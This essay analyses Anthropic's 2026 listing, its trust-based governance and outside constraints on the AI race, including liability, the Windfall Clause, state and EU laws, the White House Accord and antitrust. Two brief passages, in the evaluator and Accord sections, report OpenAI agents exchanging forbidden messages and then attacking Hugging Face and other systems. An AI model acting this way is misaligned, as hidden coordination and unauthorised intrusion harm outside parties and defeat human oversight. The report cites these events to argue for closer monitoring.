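Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups, each serving three-year terms, so that outsiders can't replace the whole board at once. Zvi expects the trust to run the company from then on, but he thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the trust will be weakest during the years that worry its creators most.

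### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a record $81.3 billion. The banks that managed the sale could buy up to 147 million more, which would bring the total to $93.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic. A separate private sale to companies including Nvidia and Google raised $26 billion.

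The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the day at $97.17. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's closing value at $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue, for example to staff with options. Reports that value Anthropic at $2 trillion use the opening price.

Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares, worth $280 million, and kept a stake worth roughly $20 billion. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, but individual holdings vary widely. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* gives separate estimates that about 2,800 employees could have at least $1 million in shares they already own and that 598 could hold at least $100 million. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth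 of their holdings on the first day.

The listing also drew protests. The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* describes an open letter accusing the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, joined a demonstration outside its headquarters to demand a ban on self-improving AI.

### What Anthropic told investors

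Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. It says it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. It also tells investors that the trust and the founders may have different interests from them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The company acknowledges that very advanced AI could be catastrophic and that its safeguards may fail.

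These warnings make it easier for Anthropic to put safety first, because an investor who bought shares after reading them can hardly claim that the company hid this possibility. But the warnings don't commit Anthropic to putting safety first, and companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The same document claims that Anthropic has a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". If that were always true, investors would not need the warning about lost profits. The claim is easier to defend over the long run, because a company may lose money by delaying one model but earn more later because customers trust the company.

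Anthropic's growth is consistent with this, but doesn't show that safety caused it. Moran reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. The Paypers attributes the growth to demand for Claude, particularly for the coding tool Claude Code. Customers may value the tool for being reliable, which is partly a safety property, or simply for writing good code.

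Zvi thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing, to look more like a normal company. He reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also says the filing presents a slowdown as a step for the whole industry, and that on its own Anthropic commits only to letting in outside evaluators. A company that believes it will lose unless it automates AI research has a strong reason not to wait, regardless of who elects its directors.

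### Pressure without votes

Tallarita argues that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to put pressure on it. Although the founders outvote them, investors who dislike such a decision can sell their shares, and a low share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay its staff in shares.

Anthropic may need a lot more money. Zvi quotes a report that it owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, most of it under agreements that it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is about $4 billion to $5 billion a month, which Anthropic has to pay whether or not it releases a new model. Existing products would still bring in revenue during a delay, so not all of that money would be wasted, but fixed bills of this size make it harder to give up income. Zvi puts Anthropic's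 total computing commitments at about $800 billion, and The Wall Street Journal puts them at $900 billion.

Anthropic's finances are strong for now. Zvi calculates that it had about $131 billion available at the end of June, before the listing, and considers it profitable by the measures that matter most. Dario Amodei reached the opposite conclusion from Tallarita, saying that the listing strengthened the company's finances and therefore its resolve "to do the right thing". He promised to take as long as needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure.

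Amodei's promise goes further than the prospectus as Zvi reads it, because the promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic did delay training its next model the same month. But the promise lets the company decide when it is confident enough, and the trust has no separate power to demand more evidence.

The founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If a delay lowered the share price by 5 per cent, a founder's $20 billion stake would lose $1 billion. A founder who keeps the pledge would bear only $200 million of that loss, and the charities would bear the other $800 million. The pledge weakens the selfish reason for haste, but a founder who cares about those charities may still see a lower share price as a loss to the world. OpenAI's nonprofit directors have a similar reason to care about the value of the nonprofit's stake.

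Most Anthropic employees haven't made a pledge on that scale. The average employee would lose about $2.2 million from the same 5 per cent fall, and the founders might ask employees to help dissolve the trust. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects so much new wealth to raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

She also doubts that the company can judge its own benefit to the public. Profits are easy to count, but people convinced that their work will cure diseases may sincerely see almost any release as good for humanity. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, is more hopeful about the listing. He expects outsiders to learn much more about Anthropic, because investors ask a lot of questions and the company will want their trust. Public shareholders might therefore make Anthropic more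 open about safety, even if they also make it less patient.

### What the trust has done so far

The trust's appointments are the clearest evidence that it has used its powers. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, says trustees put two directors on Anthropic's board, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. Kingston, who teaches business ethics, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority, as Anthropic had promised.

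There is no public evidence that the trust, or a director it chose, has changed a decision about a model. Gadinis cites the delay of Mythos as a case where the structure helped, because the trust and the founders were "aligned". But if they agreed, the founders would presumably have delayed the model without a trust. He adds that they believed they were ahead of their rivals at the time. By contrast, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee made two formal requests for delay, according to public sworn testimony.

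The absence of a known dispute is weak evidence that the trust is powerless. Board discussions are private, and founders may drop a plan because they expect the trust's directors to object. Well-chosen directors might also prevent conflicts. But a trust that never disagreed with the founders would look the same from outside.

Zvi says the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its chair, Shah, made his career in global health, and one of its newest members is Ben Bernanke, the economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. People with such backgrounds may be good at resisting pressure and choosing directors, but they would have to rely on others to tell them whether a test of an AI model was adequate, and some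 of those others work for the managers whom the trust and the board are supposed to oversee.

### The Pentagon's money

The best-known case of Anthropic turning down revenue was about how a customer could use its models, not when it would release them. In November 2024, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the contractor Palantir. Early in 2026, it resisted letting the Pentagon use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of people in the United States. Negotiations broke down in February, and the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, imposed sanctions under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

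By holding out, Anthropic risked losing one government contract and perhaps other customers afraid of offending the government. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for a principle. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required it to fall behind, because losing the Pentagon's business didn't stop it from developing or selling new models. The refusal may also have helped it attract staff and customers who approved. Kreps questions how principled the refusal was, since Anthropic had chosen to work with Palantir, whose software helps armed forces select targets. A company can consistently supply an army while refusing to build certain weapons for it, but Anthropic set its own limits and can change them.

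Dario Amodei included the clash in a list of costly decisions when he replied to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the list also included the Mythos delay, unusually strict filters against biological misuse, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin listed counterexamples, including $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

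Amodei acknowledged that someone could find an ulterior motive for each of his examples. Zvi accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other legitimate considerations left it little choice in several cases. Amodei's list and Calvin's conflict less than they appear to, because most of Amodei's examples are sales or customers that Anthropic gave up while remaining among the leaders, and most of Calvin's are things it did to stay there.

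## Constraints from outside the company

Anthropic could slow down without losing its place among the leaders if an outside rule made its rivals slow down too. Most of the rules that governments and researchers have come up with deal with safeguards and let each company choose its own speed. They also differ in whom they bind and who checks that companies obey. Who pays the checker matters as well. In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported far more truthfully after researchers stopped letting plants choose and pay them and began to check their work.

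### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law applies to every developer and doesn't rely on inspectors, because people who are harmed have their own reason to sue. If courts make a developer pay for the losses its models cause to outsiders, the developer has a reason to prevent them. Under ordinary negligence rules, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when nobody agrees on what reasonable care means for a new kind of system. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. This gives it a reason to look for safeguards that courts would not yet expect, and to hold back a model that would be too dangerous even with every known safeguard.

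Insurance turns a possible loss into a yearly premium. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A safeguard that halved this risk would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year. Without insurance, the start-up would value the safeguard at only $10 million a year, because it can't lose more than it has. If the law made it insure the whole $10 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, and the safeguard would save it $50 million of that as long as the insurer could verify that it worked. Because the insurer pays if it is wrong, it has more reason than an ordinary auditor to look for faults.

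Insurers set premiums from records of past accidents, though, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. They also pay only up to a limit. If the policy covers $10 billion and an accident does $1 trillion of damage, neither the insurer nor the start-up pays for most of it, so both have little more reason to prevent that accident than one that does $10 billion of damage. A large enough disaster might also leave no courts to award damages.

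A court could instead charge the company for the risk of a disaster while the company can still pay. Suppose a fault causes $10 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen is $1 billion, and a court could add that to the damages. The court would then have to estimate the expected cost of an event that never occurred, and experts for the two sides might differ by a factor of a hundred.

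Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force is considering whether and how to use current liability laws against AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating several of them. The task force has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report should appear around early February 2027.

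### Giving away the winner's profits

Liability makes accidents more expensive for developers. The Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes winning the AI race less valuable, because developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. It was originally meant to distribute wealth more fairly, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that it can also make a race safer.

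They add the clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which *e* measures how much a developer minds a rival's winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let *d* measure on the same scale how much a developer minds the money going to good causes rather than to itself. The developers then race as if *e* had fallen to

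*e*′ = *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

Suppose everyone's skill is public, *e* is 0.8, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. Without a clause, the leader sets its safety at 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and the chance of disaster is 62.5 per cent. Now suppose a clause requires the winner to give away half the prize, and *d* is 0.2 because the developers rather like the chosen causes. The effective value of *e* falls to 0.44, the leader raises its safety to 0.675, and the chance of disaster falls to 32.5 per cent.

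Both developers' expected scores rise, the leader's from 0.375 to 0.61 and the runner-up's from 0.075 to 0.34. The leader gains even though it gives away half of what it wins, because it is much more likely to survive and collect. Bova and colleagues find that when nobody is clearly ahead, a well-designed clause can often remove the danger completely and leave every developer better off. Developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

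A developer that refuses to sign still benefits from the others' caution, so each may prefer to stay out. Bova and colleagues would solve this by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. No developer can then benefit by refusing, but a single refusal blocks the arrangement, and a refusal is more likely when there are more developers.

The windfall clause also needs someone strong enough to enforce it, since a company that won such a prize might have the power to disrupt any legal case against it. It is encouraging that developers in the model rarely want to back out after they learn who is ahead. OpenAI's history is less encouraging. Its caps on investors' returns were a kind of windfall clause, with profits above the caps going to its nonprofit, and OpenAI dropped them when it needed more money.

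Gan's model also supports the idea, although he studied the effect of a smaller prize and not the clause itself. In his baseline, if three developers had to give away two-thirds of the prize and put no value on the donations, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. The clause thus slows developers without directly restricting how fast they can go.

### Committees and resident evaluators

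Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI safety committee, based on the audit committee that oversees a listed company's accounts. The committee would have three members, all independent directors with expertise in AI safety. They would consult experts inside and outside the company, recommend safety rules to the full board and require periodic audits.

The committee could probably catch problems that managers missed or ignored. But it would only advise the board, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. A law for start-ups would also leave out Google and Meta. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of suitable candidates on its website. That would be convenient, but the association represents investors in start-ups, whom the committee may need to resist.

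Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than a director who attends a few meetings, and they can see it sooner than an annual auditor. OpenAI's agents exchanged forbidden messages for two months before they attacked Hugging Face. An audit the previous winter would have found nothing, but an evaluator inside the company in May might have asked what the messages meant.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluators depend on an invitation that the company can withdraw. Evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if someone else pays their salaries. A law could give them a right to that access and require them to report serious problems to a regulator.

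### The laws in force

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), adopted in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the state how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies less time to report an incident.

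Neither law requires an outside audit, but Illinois's SB 315 requires one every year from 2028. California has begun to regulate AI auditors, the subject of its SB 813, and Crowell & Moring reports that new laws there create a process for validating them. Validation can keep out incompetent auditors, but a competent auditor may still go easy on a client who can replace him next year.

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties and can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

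The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design one under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The table also includes the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September.

| | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who checks | Largest fine |
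|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports | State officials | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework, incident reports | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
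| June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | Government access before release | Federal officials | None |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, audits, board committee | Auditors the companies hire | None |

A company could obey all of these constraints and still train more capable models as fast as its chips allowed.

The American fines are tiny for a large developer. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $5 million an hour, so its revenue over 12 minutes equals California's maximum fine for one violation. If revenue continued at that rate for a full year, the European maximum would be about $1.3 billion, or 11 days' revenue. A certain fine of that size would deter a company that could gain $1 billion by skipping two months of legally required tests. But if the company had only a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected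 fine would be about $650 million, and skipping the tests would be profitable. An order to withdraw the model could cost much more than the fine.

The state laws may not last. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026). Congress has also been considering the FRONTIER Act, which would put many of the same ideas, including outside evaluation, into federal law. If Congress overrode the states without passing such a law, American companies would face few constraints at home beyond their own voluntary promises.

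### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team make sure the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which OpenAI's agents had done in July.

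Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass different audits and both claim to have kept their promise. The signatories say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signers agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They will set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards.

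Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't change what a developer gains by going faster. Each developer would still refuse delays that a common rule would require. Writing the same four promises into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed.

Audits could still make AI safer by making developers put more effort into safety. Gan tests a generous version of this, in which every developer raises the share of its computing power it devotes to safety research from 5 to 25 per cent. Because the danger is lower, the developers speed up, raising the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. If a common rule also limited speed, the same safety effort would reduce the chance to 4 per cent.

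The fall of 21 percentage points, which would be a great success for a one-page agreement, is an assumption about what audits might achieve, since Gan has no way to measure how well auditors or board committees work. He also has to set the share of computing power that goes to safety himself. Computing power that serves customers earns nothing in his model, so developers free to choose would move it into safety. The percentages also depend on his illustrative 75 per cent risk.

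The argument is also limited because developers in Gan's model can't react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can, and restraint is easier to sustain if each company quickly learns how advanced its rival's unreleased systems are. An auditor inside every frontier developer could supply that information, but the Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so for now the auditors may learn it and tell only their clients. Requiring auditors to disclose when a company had trained a more capable model might slow the race more than requiring stricter audits.

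### Agreeing to slow down

Developers that would lose too much business by slowing down alone might agree to slow down together, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making such agreements. Suppose three developers agree to postpone their next models by six months. Their customers wait longer for better models, and meanwhile none of the three has to cut the price of its old model to compete with a rival's new one. A cartel could make the same agreement for profit and claim that it was for safety.

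In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) writes that developers could test each other's models, report accidents to each other, share computing power for safety research, or agree to pause if a model crossed some threshold of danger. He discusses the risk that courts would see such cooperation as restricting output, dividing up the market or sharing commercially sensitive information. He also argues that companies may avoid harmless cooperation because they fear a lawsuit, even one they would win. Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on this in 2024.

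Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement among developers to "pace" AI, and warns that the regular meetings the Accord calls for may raise similar concerns.

American courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. According to Gan, Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to joint research and standard-setting that meet certain conditions. An agreement on how to test models therefore looks much safer legally than an agreement on release dates, although agreeing on release dates would do more to slow a race.

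Gan thinks competition law could reasonably treat limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. When developers in his model use less computing power for capability research, they have more left to serve customers, who get more of the AI that already exists but wait longer for more capable AI. His model has no prices, so he can't use it to show that customers would be better off, and he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

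Felstead wants Congress and regulators to create safe harbours, or categories of cooperation that companies know are legal, based on existing laws for joint research and information-sharing. A narrow safe harbour could allow agreements on safety tests and the speed of research but forbid discussion of prices, and it could require companies to publish their agreements. It would still need inspectors, because each company could gain an advantage by secretly going faster than it promised.

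If Congress limited the speed of AI development, companies would slow down to obey the law and would not need an agreement with one another. The law would also bind any company that refused to join such an agreement. But a government that wants faster development is unlikely to pass such a law. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, who said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and welcomed their overtaking one another every week. In race models, this overtaking is the source of the danger.

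### Who can afford the rules

Rules can also reduce the number of developers. If audits, reports and safety staff cost every company $20 million a year, they would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but a fifth of the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million. If the smaller company closes or sells itself to a larger one, the industry loses a developer that might have used different methods. Fan and Nguyen admit that their committees would be expensive for start-ups, which need all the money they can raise to build their models, but think the danger justifies the expense. Europe's minimum of €15 million also weighs more heavily on small companies. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the largest possible fine is 30 per cent of turnover, ten times the proportion for a large company.

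Compulsory insurance would probably be harder on small developers than audits would be. An insurer might cover a trillion-dollar company for $10 billion of damage and refuse a start-up at any price it could pay. Yet insurance would change the start-up's behavior more, because the start-up has less of its own money to lose.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California largely does with its $500 million revenue threshold. This protects diversity among developers, but it relies on small companies being less dangerous. A company well below the threshold might still release an open-weight model capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon. A threshold based on what a model can do would address that problem better, though someone would have to test small companies' models to find out whether the rules applied.

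The critics' deeper worry is that large companies ask for rules because small ones can't afford to comply with them. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat". Large companies also help to shape the rules in ways that a start-up with ten employees has little chance of matching. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

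One reply is that compliance costs are a small part of what keeps newcomers away from the frontier. A company that can spend billions of dollars on chips can also spend $20 million on audits. The objection is stronger for companies that adapt existing models or train cheaper ones, so it matters a lot where lawmakers set the threshold.

Companies' influence can also produce rules that are too weak. The six companies that signed the Accord accepted no penalties and no limit on speed, and they hire their own auditors. Someone worried about their influence therefore has as much reason to object to a weak agreement as to a strict law. A company may also profit from a rule that is good for everyone else, so judging a rule requires looking at what it does, not only at why the company supports it.

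The critics' case is strongest against limits on speed, because some of these limits would protect the leaders. A law that delays every developer by three months leaves the leader three months further ahead of its rivals than a law that delays only the leader, so a company that asks for an equal delay is asking to keep its lead. Gan's common rule also preserves the lead, since it leaves everyone's chance of winning the prize unchanged. Under a ceiling on capability, a leader that reaches the ceiling has to wait while its rivals catch up, so a company that asks for one is offering to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that paces also waits, but by choice. It stops at a chosen distance above the level that safety research has reached, and pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.
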